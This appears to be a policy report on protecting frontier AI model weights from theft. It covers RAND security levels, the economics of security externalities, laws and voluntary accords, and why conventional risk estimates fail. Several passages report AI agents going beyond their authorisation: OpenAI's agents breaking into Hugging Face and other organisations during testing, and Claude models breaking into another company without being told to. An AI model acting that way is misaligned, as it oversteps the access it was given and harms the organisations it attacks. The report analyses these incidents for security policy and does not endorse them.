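MATS, a research training programme, reports that the team is now working with laboratories to build mock SL5 data centres. Tests in these could settle some arguments that interviews can't. For example, the team could have researchers do a week's normal work in one and measure how much it slowed them down.

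The Institute for Security and Technology thinks that, on the present course, AI will probably automate AI research before any laboratory reaches SL5. It gives no calculation, and it hosts a project to prevent this outcome. But the concern is reasonable given OpenAI's expectation, cited in the draft, of automated researchers by 2028.

Work on less demanding standards has also begun. The agenda for a July 2026 NIST workshop (NIST, 2026) lists talks on the SL5 draft and on a "RAND SL3 Standard". In the same month, Guo and Tomlinson (2026) published a NIST draft, *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, which builds on experience with supercomputers. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) argues that data centres for frontier models are a distinct class of infrastructure because they concentrate so much value in one place. An SL3 standard could be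 useful sooner than an SL5 standard because laboratories appear to be much closer to SL3.

### Where the laboratories stand

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3, citing two people familiar with the matter. Reuters, in a story carried by Daily Sabah, said it could not verify the report. Neither company immediately responded to its request for comment.

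Even if the sources are right, "just below SL3" could mean very different things. A laboratory that lacked only decoy files might be no less secure than one at SL3. But the phrase could also describe a laboratory whose researchers can still copy the weights to any server, which would lack the level's most important protection.

The companies' published safety policies describe what they commit to do, but don't show that the security measures are in place or work. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares 12 of these policies, including the 2025 versions from OpenAI and Anthropic, and lists the security of model weights among their common components. RAND complained in 2024 that such policies had not yet defined concrete security measures.

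OpenAI's statements about particular incidents are more specific. It said that the code repository outside researchers reached in July held no weights, and that it had no indication that the engineer accused of planting a recorder had taken any weights. Both statements are consistent with OpenAI protecting its weights much better than its other secrets, roughly as a laboratory near SL3 would. But both are the company's own accounts, and neither incident was a determined attempt to steal a model.

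The outside researchers' break-in is independent evidence, but mainly about OpenAI's ordinary systems. A proper test of SL3 would give skilled outsiders the source code and an employee's login, and ask them to get the weights out. RAND includes such tests in SL3. Even a short published summary of a laboratory's results would be better evidence than two anonymous sources. On the day of the Financial Times report, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, called for independent evaluators to get access to developers' internal systems, though he was talking about models' capabilities and safety measures in general.

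The report is plausible but unconfirmed. If it is right, the two companies can stop many criminals and perhaps most insiders, but they are not ready for an ordinary operation by a leading intelligence service.

### How much a level proves

RAND says its security levels are neither a complete standard nor a system for checking compliance, although Daily Sabah describes them as a "widely accepted set of standards". Nobody certifies a laboratory at SL3, so two assessors could disagree about the same company. The SL5 draft would let a company's own security chief approve its buildings, and it asks whether that would give any real assurance.

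RAND accepts that a fixed list can distract a company from its particular weaknesses. But it argues that letting companies choose their own goals is worse when a theft could harm the public, because they can reach "wildly different" ideas of what is secure enough. It wants security teams to use the levels as a starting point and adapt them. This is a sensible use of the scheme, but it gives little support for treating a laboratory's level as a test score.

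A single number also doesn't show which attackers a laboratory can stop. SL3 covers both criminal gangs and disloyal employees, and RAND's list includes the measures against both. A single rating is adequate for a laboratory that has completed SL3, but one that has nearly completed it might be strong against gangs and weak against its own staff, or the reverse. Rating the two defences separately would be more informative.

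The most serious doubt is whether implementing every measure on the list would make a laboratory secure. RAND assigned each measure to the lowest security level whose attackers could carry out the attack it prevents, then revised the lists with experts. Nobody has tested whether laboratories that meet SL4 keep states out. The experts' views ranged from believing that SL3 is enough against every attacker to believing that no system would significantly hinder the strongest states.

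The lists also differ. RAND's SL3 requires people with access to the weights to be screened every six months, but the SL5 draft calls for screening the most trusted staff only every 13 months, alongside intensive monitoring. A laboratory could follow the SL5 draft on this point and still not meet SL3's requirement.

RAND warns that strength in one area doesn't make up for a gap in another, because a single forgotten copy of the weights can make every other protection useless. It therefore requires two independent layers of defence at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. Testing these layers is a much better check than listing the installed products. Testers examine each layer as if all the others had already failed, and they fail the whole system if any layer fails.

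The benefit of layered defences depends on the layers being independent. If they are, and an attacker has a 30% chance of getting through each one, the chance of getting through all of them is 9% with two layers, 0.8% with four and less than 0.01% with eight. But if one administrator can switch off all eight, and the attacker has a 2% chance of recruiting that person, the total risk can't fall below 2%. Requiring a second person's approval to switch off any layer would reduce that risk, but adding a ninth layer would hardly help.

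## Who bears the cost, and who checks

Security that could stop a state from stealing a model would take a laboratory a great deal of money and time, but much of the benefit would go to people outside the company. When a laboratory decides how much to spend on preventing theft, the harm that a stolen model could do to the public is what economists call an externality, a cost that one party's decision imposes on others.

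### The laboratory's calculation and the public's

Suppose the theft of a model would cost the laboratory $10 billion and everyone else $90 billion. A new security measure costs $2 billion and lowers the chance of theft by 10 percentage points, for example from 30% to 20%. Its expected benefit is:

benefit = reduction in the chance of theft × loss from a theft

For the laboratory, the benefit is 0.1 × $10 billion, or $1 billion. The measure costs $2 billion, so the laboratory would lose $1 billion by adopting it. For society as a whole, including the laboratory, the benefit is 0.1 × $100 billion, or $10 billion, which leaves $8 billion after paying for the measure.

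The laboratory would still buy a measure with the same effect if it cost less than $1 billion, so its own interest gives the public some protection. At prices between $1 billion and $10 billion, buying the measure would benefit the public but not the laboratory. *AI Security Priorities* places the strongest security in this range, because each further layer costs much more than the last while the benefits spread across society. It estimates that laboratories could pay for SL3 themselves within about a year and SL4 within two or three, but that SL5 would take at least five years and need government help.

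These dollar figures are invented, and someone who thinks laboratories already spend enough could accept the reasoning but dispute the $90 billion. If a theft cost the public only $5 billion, the total benefit would be $1.5 billion, and the measure would not be worth its cost even to society. Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, describes a different objection from supporters of light regulation, who argue that companies need no further incentive because they already want to avoid a catastrophe or Chinese dominance. Many people at the laboratories probably do care about the public, but they still have to justify the extra $2 billion to investors.

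A government could close the gap by paying part of the cost. If it paid $1.2 billion of the $2 billion, the laboratory would spend $800 million for a benefit of $1 billion, and the public would gain $9 billion for its $1.2 billion. In theory, courts could achieve the same by making the laboratory compensate everyone harmed by its stolen model. But victims may never learn that a stolen model was involved, and a company can't pay out more than it is worth.

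### Why the gap is smaller for a hospital

Suppose a data breach would cost a hospital $5 million and its patients another $2 million that they never recover. A measure that lowers the chance of a breach by 10 percentage points is worth $500,000 to the hospital and $700,000 to the hospital and its patients combined. The hospital's decision goes against the public interest only if the measure costs between $500,000 and $700,000. In the laboratory's case, the top of the equivalent range is ten times the bottom. The hospital's real gap is larger than $200,000 because the example leaves out harm that is hard to price, such as the exposure of a diagnosis.

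The gap is wider for power companies and software suppliers, whose failures also harm other people. A power company loses some revenue in a blackout, but its customers may lose far more.

Even a hospital can spread an attack to other organisations. In 2017 the WannaCry ransomware used a leaked hacking tool to spread between computers worldwide, and it severely disrupted Britain's National Health Service. The US National Security Agency had built the tool but did not pay for the cancelled appointments. *AI Security Priorities* cites WannaCry as an example of how a single leaked capability can cause global disruption.

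### Competition and the warnings at OpenAI

Security also takes time, and if extra checks delay a model by a month, some customers will go to a competitor. The laboratory loses those sales, but the customers still get a good model, so the delay harms the laboratory more than it harms society. Competition therefore gives laboratories another reason to do too little about security.

The Indian Express reports that OpenAI employees had raised security concerns with the company's leaders and board before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Some of them concluded that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about security. Three people also said that OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, including the closed environments in which it tests new models. Staff often changed those tools and did not always check whether the changes had created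 a vulnerability.

The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reports that two employees emailed top executives about inadequate security months before OpenAI's agents attacked other organisations. The executives told them the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time.

OpenAI's spokeswoman, Elana Widmann, responded to the first report by saying that the company was among the most targeted organisations in the world and invested heavily in security. She said its recent actions showed the security programme "identifying risks and responding decisively". OpenAI also said it now reviews its internal tools regularly.

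In August 2026, OpenAI executive Thibault Sottiaux moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security work, according to one person who spoke to Reuters. Arab 48's *مخاوف من الوصول إلى معلومات حساسة داخل "أوبن إيه آي"* (2026) describes what seems to be the same effort. OpenAI said that 25% of its product engineers had searched for weaknesses, using its coding tool Codex to reproduce flaws in isolated environments and prepare fixes. In November it announced another round with Cathedral Systems, the start-up that had just claimed to have hacked into Anthropic. It also raised its rewards for outsiders who report flaws to as much as $172,000.

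The critics are mostly anonymous, and people who lose an argument inside a company may remember the company as indifferent. But the reassignment gives their account some support, because security work that could occupy a quarter of the engineers in August had probably needed doing for a while. OpenAI could fairly answer that it needed more security than before because models had become much better at hacking.

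The timing also fits the externality argument. The engineers moved the month after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and that break-in brought OpenAI bad publicity and official scrutiny. A spy who quietly copied a model would bring neither, so the company would not face the same pressure to improve.

### What the outside checks require

If a laboratory's own interest is not enough to make it adequately secure, someone else has to set a standard and check that the laboratory meets it. Few existing forms of oversight do both.

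| Check | What security it requires | Who verifies it | What follows from failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies' own safety frameworks | Whatever the company promises | Mostly the company | Criticism |
| EU code of practice | Measures against attackers the company must name, including insiders | The EU's AI Office | Under the AI Act, a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
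| Laws in California, New York and Illinois | A published plan, and safety audits in Illinois | State officials, with auditors in Illinois | In California, a fine of up to $1 million per violation |
| White House accord | Controls on models' behaviour, with no mention of theft | An outside auditor or evaluator | No legal penalty |
| Representative Khanna's letters | None, but they request details of attempted thefts | Nobody | Political pressure |

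### What the companies promise

After a summit in Seoul in 2024, twelve companies published frameworks that explain how they would manage catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study for the nonprofit SaferAI, scored them on 65 criteria. Amazon scored highest for security measures, at 74%, with nearly three pages of detail that included the encryption standards it uses. Microsoft scored 49%, Anthropic and OpenAI 40% each, and Meta 10%. The Korean company Naver and xAI both scored zero. xAI had written only that it had "implemented appropriate information security standards".

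These scores rate companies' promises, so Amazon may not have the best-protected models, and xAI may have good security that it chose not to describe. Still, outsiders can't hold a company to security measures it hasn't promised.

Promises of outside verification were even rarer. Only Anthropic and OpenAI described a substantive process for it, and each scored 25%. Anthropic planned independent audits but did not commit to them. OpenAI required audits for models at its "High" capability level but gave no details for the level above, "Critical", where a theft would presumably do more harm.

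Both companies also left themselves room to lower their standards if a competitor was less careful. Anthropic's framework stated that the company "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer had an equally dangerous model without equivalent safeguards, because Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would then be small. That makes sense if the other model is free to download, since a thief gains little by stealing a second one, but less sense if the competitor's model is just badly guarded, because a careful laboratory still keeps its own model from thieves. If every company measures itself against the least careful one, they can all end up lowering their safeguards.

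Anthropic's earlier policy also committed it to pausing training of more capable models if its safeguards were inadequate, but it dropped that pledge in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies on published safety roadmaps and risk reports. Readers can complain if the company misses its own targets, but they have no power to make it stop training.

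Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that independent reviewers found OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause. The reviewers were grading companies for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which gave safety frameworks marks from B- to F. Those marks cover far more than security, and the institute campaigns against large-scale risks from AI, so its panel may mark strictly.

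The change has a reasonable defence, because a laboratory that pauses alone bears all the losses while its competitors carry on and may take less care. But for the same reason, the public can't rely on a voluntary pledge when competition is intense, which is when the pledge is most useful.

### Laws that require a plan

The EU has the strongest of these rules. Its AI Act requires the makers of the most capable general-purpose models to provide an "adequate" level of cybersecurity for each model and the machines it runs on. A company can show that it complies by signing the code of practice and sending its framework to the AI Office. The word "adequate" is the weak point, because the company proposes which attackers it should be able to stop, and the office must then judge whether that is enough.

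The plan required by California's SB 53 must cover, among other things, how the developer protects the weights of unreleased models. A company can comply by publishing a weak plan and following it. Stelling and colleagues add that it remains unclear what would count as a violation.

SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state, but the theft of weights counts as one only if it results in death or injury. A laboratory that lost its best model to a foreign intelligence service could therefore have nothing to report under that heading until somebody was hurt. The law does protect certain employees who report a catastrophic risk, which might help people with warnings like those at OpenAI.

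The size of the fines also matters. The $2 billion measure is worth buying only if the laboratory in the example stands to lose another $1 billion, and California's maximum fine is $1 million. A fine of 3% of turnover would be $1.5 billion for a company with a turnover of $50 billion, which would be enough to change the decision if the company thought the regulator would probably catch it.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is broadly similar to California's law. Illinois goes further by requiring safety audits, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's summary, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). In October California also created a process for validating AI auditors. Audits could help a great deal, but one that examines only how a model behaves would not reveal whether someone could steal the model. Congress is considering a national law,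 the FRONTIER Act, that would include independent evaluation.

### A voluntary accord and letters from Congress

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. The companies agreed to four layers of oversight: internal controls, a team that checks them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board.

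The controls concern how models behave, including whether they "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". None of the four commitments, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, mentions protecting weights from theft, so an auditor could find every control working while a spy copied the model. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not establish a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method, so two companies could pass very different audits.

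The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. This could solve the competition problem, because careful companies would not lose customers to less careful rivals if all of them had to meet the same standards. But Crowell & Moring report that plaintiffs have already brought antitrust suits over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. *AI Security Priorities* suggests a legal minimum for all laboratories as one way to let them compete on equal terms. This would achieve the same result without a private agreement between competitors, but it would not bind foreign laboratories.

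The day after the signing, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (the company behind xAI's models). He asked for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile party to steal their model weights, and for details of their defences, according to Alper's *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*.

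Complete answers would fill a large gap in what outsiders know, but Khanna was not the committee's chairman and could not compel a reply on his own. Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026) describes an earlier request, a letter that he and dozens of other members sent to the two companies in August about their security lapses. Both companies sent some information, but Casar judged both replies insufficient. The companies have a legitimate reason to withhold some details from the public, because a list of failed attacks and working defences would help the next attacker. A confidential report to an official body would avoid this problem.

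### Help from the state

Laboratories need some information and capabilities that only governments have. An intelligence agency may know, for example, that a foreign intelligence service has found a flaw in a product the laboratory uses, but it often can't tell anyone who lacks a security clearance. *AI Security Priorities* recommends ways to share such warnings. It also recommends that government hackers test a laboratory's defences with methods that private testers don't have, and that governments support vetting, which could then look into an applicant's finances and foreign contacts much more deeply than an employer can. One danger it cites is North Korean operatives, who have used stolen identities to get remote jobs at American technology companies.

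A government can also threaten to punish a state that steals a model. The experts consulted for *AI Security Priorities* ranked a national policy of deterrence as the most important task. But the paper warns that publicly naming AI laboratories as strategic assets could draw attention to their value and their weaknesses. It also discloses that several of its recommendations, including public-private partnerships and audits, could bring business to Irregular, where three of the paper's authors work.

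Arnold would go much further for the most dangerous models. He proposes that the government audit their data centres, vet and clear the staff, and classify the models and the methods for building them as state secrets. Less dangerous models would face lighter rules or none. He compares the laboratories to private nuclear facilities and argues that a company can't defend itself against a hostile state on its own.

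The main objection is that protecting a laboratory gives a government power over it. If officials decide who may work there, they can withdraw a clearance in a dispute about something else. Such disputes already happen. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* reports that the Pentagon banned Anthropic over disagreements about AI safety, and that in June 2026 the US government blocked the company from releasing its model Mythos to foreigners for over two weeks. Blocking the release may have been a sensible precaution. But a government that also chose the staff and ran the data centre could take a powerful model for its own use, and few people would be in a position to object.

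*House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes a bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. The government could use this power to stop a dangerous agent or to punish a company that had fallen out of favour.

Secrecy would make such abuse harder to detect. The public knows about the warnings at OpenAI because employees could talk to reporters. If the laboratory's methods had been state secrets, some of those conversations might have been crimes, and independent graders would have less information to assess. Arnold has written extensively about the harm of excessive government secrecy, but he accepts secrecy here because he thinks theft by China would be worse. Secrecy also doesn't guarantee safety, as the leak of the tool behind WannaCry showed.

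*AI Security Priorities* warns that overly strict vetting could deter candidates, slow research and leave too much depending on the few people with access.

The kinds of government help carry very different risks, so a laboratory and a government can agree to some without the others. A warning about a planned attack gives an agency almost no control over the company. Money for a secure data centre gives it little if the contract lets the laboratory keep control of its models. Tests by government hackers are riskier, because the agency learns how to break in and may have its own reasons to do so. A laboratory could ask for an independent observer and fix every weakness before the agency's next test.

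Classifying research and giving the government control over hiring are the hardest measures to reverse, and the case for them rests on a threat that the public can't yet measure. A government that wants these powers should first share its intelligence with the laboratories and pay for better defences. If theft still looks likely, it could require clearances only for the few people who can copy the weights, allow appeals to a court, and give staff a protected way to report misconduct.

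## Why ordinary risk estimates fail for a laboratory

Whether a laboratory should spend $2 billion on a security measure depends on how likely a theft is and how much harm it would do. A company that only uses AI faces the same two questions about fraud, but can usually answer them with a simple calculation.

### Expected annual loss

The calculation multiplies how often something happens by what it costs each time:

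expected annual loss = incidents per year × loss per incident

Suppose a company expects three frauds every ten years, each costing $400,000. Its expected annual loss is 0.3 × $400,000, or $120,000. The textbook *Invitation to Cybersecurity* recommends comparing this figure before and after adding a security measure, and rejecting the measure if it costs more than it saves. If phoning to confirm large payments would prevent half of the frauds, it would save $60,000 a year, so the company should make the calls if they cost less than that.

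The company can estimate the 0.3 without decades of its own records because many similar companies face the same frauds. If 1,000 of them report 300 frauds in a year, the true rate is probably between 0.27 and 0.33. Criminals keep using tricks that work, so last year's rate is a fair guide to next year's. The loss is also limited to what the company is able to pay. The result may still be off by a third, but an error of that size would seldom change what the company should buy.

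### The same formula for stolen weights

A laboratory can only guess at both the probability of a theft and the loss that would result. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance that somebody steals the weights of its best model is between 0.1% and 10% a year, and that the total loss, including harm to the public, would be between $1 billion and $10 trillion. The expected annual loss is then between $1 million and $1 trillion.

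| Yearly chance of theft | Loss of $1 billion | Loss of $100 billion | Loss of $10 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $1 million | $100 million | $10 billion |
| 1% | $10 million | $1 billion | $100 billion |
| 10% | $100 million | $10 billion | $1 trillion |

A result of $1 million would justify hiring a few more security staff, while $1 trillion would justify almost any precaution, including not training the model. Nothing in the calculation makes the middle value of $1 billion more likely than the others, so it isn't a safe compromise.

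Most of the spread in the risk estimate comes from uncertainty about the size of the loss. Even if the chance of theft were known to be exactly 1%, the estimate would still range from $10 million to $100 billion.

### What an empty record proves

There is no publicly confirmed theft of weights from a frontier laboratory to count, and it is tempting to conclude that such thefts must be rare. Suppose five laboratories have each operated for four years without a theft, which makes 20 laboratory-years. If the chance of a theft is p in every one of those years, and the years are independent, the chance of seeing no thefts at all is (1 − p)²⁰. Statisticians often report the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%, called the 95% upper bound:

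p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 14%

With a 10% chance of an incident each year, there is still about a one in eight chance of having none in 20 years, so such a record can't rule out anything in the table.

Surgeons have the same problem when they estimate the risk of an operation that has never gone badly wrong. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend dividing 3 by the number of operations, if there have been more than 30, to get an upper bound on the risk. After 3,000 operations without a disaster, the upper bound is 0.1%. Surgeons can collect that many operations, but five laboratories would need 600 years to collect 3,000 laboratory-years.

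The 14% bound also depends on every theft becoming public. If only one theft in five would be detected and made public, the yearly chance of a public theft is p ÷ 5. The empty record puts that chance below about 14%, so p, the yearly chance of any theft, could be as high as about 70%.

O'Reilly's *Case Summary* lists independent events and a constant probability among the conditions for the surgeons' rule, and laboratories meet neither. Laboratories use some of the same cloud companies, chips and software, and the same few states would want to steal from them. If one laboratory escapes because a certain intelligence service is busy elsewhere, the others probably escape that year too. If the 20 years are therefore only as informative as 5 independent ones, the upper bound rises to 45%, even when every theft becomes public. If only one theft in five becomes public, the record sets no upper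 bound below 100%, because even if thieves succeeded every year, there would still be about a one-in-three chance that none of the thefts became public.

The figures of 14%, 45% and 70% are upper bounds on the chance of theft, the highest values that the evidence can't easily exclude. Using them as best guesses leads to inconsistent results. Suppose a laboratory considers hacking, bribery and burglary separately, finds no theft by any of them in 20 years, and gives each a yearly chance of 14%. Together they would give a 36% chance of at least one theft in a given year, although the same record puts the upper bound for all thefts combined at 14%. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that pessimism compounds in this way.

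Winkler, Smith and Fryback argue in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that it is "better to be candid than conservative". They recommend starting from a prior, a probability that reflects everything else one knows, and then adjusting it for the lack of recorded events. That is good advice, but it doesn't produce agreement here. Someone whose prior is equivalent to having seen one theft in 100 laboratory-years would lower the estimate from 1% to 0.8% after 20 more laboratory-years without a theft. Someone whose prior is equivalent to one theft in 10 laboratory-years would lower it from 10% to 3.3%. The second person would still expect four times as many thefts as the first, down from ten times, entirely because their priors differed.

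### Thefts that nobody notices

The one-in-five figure is invented, but victims do fail to notice thefts. SC Media's *METR discloses 2 security incidents, including $600,000 model credit theft* (2026) reports that attackers stole a key METR used for running AI models and spent about $600,000 of free credits over three weeks. METR said it hadn't noticed at once because its normal usage is so high and the key had no spending limit. Missing credits eventually show up in an account, but copied weights would not.

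More recorded security incidents don't always mean more attacks. A laboratory that improves its monitoring may discover thefts it would once have missed, so its estimated risk would go up even as its security got better. Poor monitoring causes a worse error, because a laboratory that misses thefts appears safer than it is.

### Attackers who adapt

A company can estimate how often its hard drives fail because the estimate doesn't affect the failure rate. But thieves adapt to the defences a laboratory chooses based on its estimates. If a laboratory decides that bribery is rare and spends its money on network security, bribery becomes the better way in, and the low estimate that justified the decision is no longer accurate.

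Even ordinary criminals change quickly enough to make old data misleading. The average ransom received by criminals using LockBit, a service that rents out ransomware, fell from about $30,000 in 2024 to about $5,000 in 2025, after police had disrupted the service. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) report these figures in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* and expect to keep revising and replacing their models for this reason. An estimate from early 2024 would have been several times too high a year later, even though the crime had thousands of known victims.

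### Models that keep changing

The models worth stealing also change. Most of those 20 quiet years would concern models that anyone can now match with a free download, so they give little indication of how hard a state would try to steal a model that could speed up its own AI research.

New models can also cause new kinds of incident, for which there is no past frequency to base an estimate on. In June 2026 a table of known incidents would have had no entry for AI agents that break into another company without being told to. Claude models had been doing so since April, but Anthropic did not yet know. *OpenAI says AI models went rogue during testing* (Satter, 2026) reports that OpenAI called the attack on Hugging Face "unprecedented". Matt Suiche, an engineer at the security company Tolmo, told Satter that Tolmo's own agents already produced similar results without the latest models. If Suiche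 is right, the danger had existed for some time before it appeared in incident statistics.

### Rare and enormous losses

Suppose 999 out of 1,000 thefts of a frontier model would cost $1 billion each and the last would cost $10 trillion. The average would be about $11 billion, with roughly nine-tenths of it coming from that one theft. If one in 100 thefts cost $10 trillion instead, the average would be about $101 billion, although the typical theft would still cost $1 billion.

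Nobody could use experience to tell these two situations apart. At the lower rate, the first ten thefts would almost certainly all cost $1 billion each. At the higher rate, they would all cost that much about nine times out of ten. An analyst who averaged their costs would probably report $1 billion in both cases.

Distributions like this are called fat-tailed, and they are hard to estimate by intuition. Murray and colleagues suggest modelling the extreme losses separately, and add that decision-makers may prefer to know the chance that harm exceeds a given amount. That seems right for a laboratory, because a guaranteed loss of $1 billion and a 0.1% chance of losing $1 trillion have the same expected value but call for very different preparations.

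### Disagreement about what a stolen model could do

More data on thefts wouldn't settle how much harm a stolen model would cause, because people disagree about what would happen afterwards. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, thieves would lack the reputational, legal and commercial reasons that developers have to be careful. The harm also depends on how soon a free model matches the stolen one and whether the thief has enough chips. One expert may expect the theft to give a few months' advantage in hacking, while another may expect it to let a hostile state overtake everyone in AI research.

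Averaging two experts' estimates doesn't help much. If one says $1 billion and the other $10 trillion, the average is about $5 trillion, which neither believes. The average would also barely change if the lower estimate were wrong by a factor of ten.

### The models of 2025 and 2026

The most detailed published attempt to put numbers on such risks covers nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by a leading state. Murray and colleagues wanted to know how much AI increases the harm from each. They calculate annual harm as:

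attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success

None of the nine attacks is the theft of a frontier model. Brown and colleagues model such a theft, but only by one route, and their result depends on an assumed daily chance of detection.

One of the nine scenarios involves ten-person gangs that use software flaws to attack companies with 75 to 250 employees, lock their files and threaten to publish stolen data. The estimates for a world without AI begin with these inputs:

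| | Low (5th percentile) | Most likely | High (95th percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 1 | 10 | 40 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 75 | 200 | 500 |

Murray and colleagues arrived at ten gangs by assuming that about 700 criminal groups and individuals work with the main ransomware suppliers, and that about 200 of these are gangs of the right size. They kept the 40% that attack companies of this size, then the 40% of those that both lock and steal data, and finally the 29% that get in through software flaws. The sources conflict about how many gangs both lock and steal data, and doubling that share would double the estimate.

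The number of attempts is just as uncertain. Three ways of estimating it gave 150, 350 and 400 a year, and the researchers settled on 200. One published count of 493 million ransomware attempts in 2022 would mean about 160,000 per criminal. That count presumably includes every phishing email or automated scan, so the meaning of "attempt" also varies between sources.

With the most likely values, these gangs would make 2,000 attempts a year. The total is 75 if both inputs are at the low end and 20,000 if both are at the high end. The two inputs are unlikely to be at the same extreme, but the estimate is still uncertain even though this is one of the best-documented crimes on the internet. The calculation also has to include the chance of success and the damage.

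Nine security experts then estimated how AI would change the inputs for this scenario. Each had to give 50 estimates twice, so the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5, playing five different experts, for the other eight scenarios. They compared the two methods on the ransomware case. Claude's estimates of probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of gangs, were up to 70% lower. In some comparisons, the two methods' resulting increases in total harm differed by more than a factor of ten.

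In the AI estimates, harm rose in seven of the nine scenarios when attackers had the best AI of the time and fell in two, including espionage by a leading state. The AI-generated rationale was that current tools might hinder such skilled attackers. But the AI estimates also had narrower ranges than the original ones, which removed some of the rare, large losses that had raised the average. At least part of the fall therefore comes from the estimation method rather than from how AI affects espionage.

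Espionage is the scenario closest to the theft of a frontier model and the hardest to check, because nobody can run a realistic experiment with a foreign intelligence service. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions.

The wider field has not agreed on a better method. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, found no consensus on what the state of the art is, although the EU's code of practice tells companies to use it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) calls such modelling "nascent" and says researchers have not sufficiently explored the limits of expert judgement in it.

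### Whether a rough number is better than none

Supporters of these models often point to nuclear power. In 1975 the *Reactor Safety Study*, published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, estimated the chance of accidents too rare to estimate from past cases by breaking each accident into smaller failures, giving each failure a probability and combining them. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) notes that the commission also uses expert judgement successfully, and argues that early models of AI risk will have to rely on it heavily.

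The comparison is encouraging but only partly fits. Jackson and colleagues point out that engineers can list the ways a reactor might fail, whereas a general-purpose AI system can fail in ways nobody has listed. Reactor parts also don't search for weaknesses to exploit, as an attacker does. Jackson and colleagues find a similar problem with FAIR, the most mature method for calculating ordinary cyber risk. FAIR breaks risk down into the frequency of attacks, the victim's vulnerability and the size of the loss. Its designers had human attackers with fairly stable habits in mind, and it can't represent an AI system that acts as the attacker.

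A better argument for numbers is that they show people what they disagree about. Suppose one adviser calls the risk of weight theft "modest" and another calls it "serious". Asked for figures, the first gives a 1% chance a year of losing $2 billion, and the second gives a 2% chance of losing $2 trillion. Their expected annual losses are $20 million and $40 billion. The estimates differ by a factor of two on the chance of theft and a factor of a thousand on the harm, so the advisers should discuss what a thief could do with the model instead of wasting money on another study of attackers.

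Companies mostly describe risk in words rather than numbers. OpenAI's framework defines its "High" level as abilities that "significantly increase existing risk vectors for severe harm". Two readers could accept that definition while one takes it to mean a 5% increase and the other a tenfold increase. Stelling and colleagues scored the framework's risk-modelling method at 9%, partly because the framework gives so little detail on how OpenAI determines probability and severity.

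These supporters are not independent of each other. Murray also co-wrote the workshop paper and works at SaferAI, the nonprofit that published the framework scores. This overlap doesn't weaken their argument, but papers from overlapping groups shouldn't count as separate endorsements.

The main danger is that people will quote a number without its caveats. An executive who reads that espionage risk falls when spies use AI may never learn about the narrow ranges that helped produce that result. A published figure can also influence the next expert's estimate, and Murray and colleagues worry that their reviewers stayed too close to the values they were shown. Publishing the inputs and ranges with the total reduces both problems, though it won't help if people quote only the total.

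Rough models are most reliable for comparisons in which the largest uncertainty cancels out. If one measure halves the chance of theft and another that costs the same reduces it by a tenth, the first is better whether a theft would cost $1 billion or $10 trillion. But a laboratory can't use the same model to decide whether either measure is worth $2 billion, because that depends on the size of the loss.

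## Choosing security without agreed probabilities

A laboratory that can't put a probability on the theft of a model still has to decide which defences to build. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where someone can calculate the odds or count similar cases, as a fire insurer does, from uncertainty, where nobody can do either. A hospital's losses from fraud are mostly risk in Knight's sense, while a laboratory's losses from a stolen model are mostly uncertainty.

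Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of RAND described a harder problem, deep uncertainty, in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). The people making a decision don't know, or can't agree on, how causes lead to effects, how likely the outcomes are, or how to value them. A laboratory's executives may disagree about all three. One might think open models would catch up with a stolen model within months, while another thinks the thief could use it to automate AI research. They might also disagree about how likely a theft is. Even if they agreed on both questions, one might accept a year's delay to research for a little more safety and the other might not.

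A person deciding alone can turn a hunch into a probability by asking which bets they would accept. Some statisticians would argue that anybody can do this, but it doesn't help a board whose members would accept very different bets.

### Asking experts

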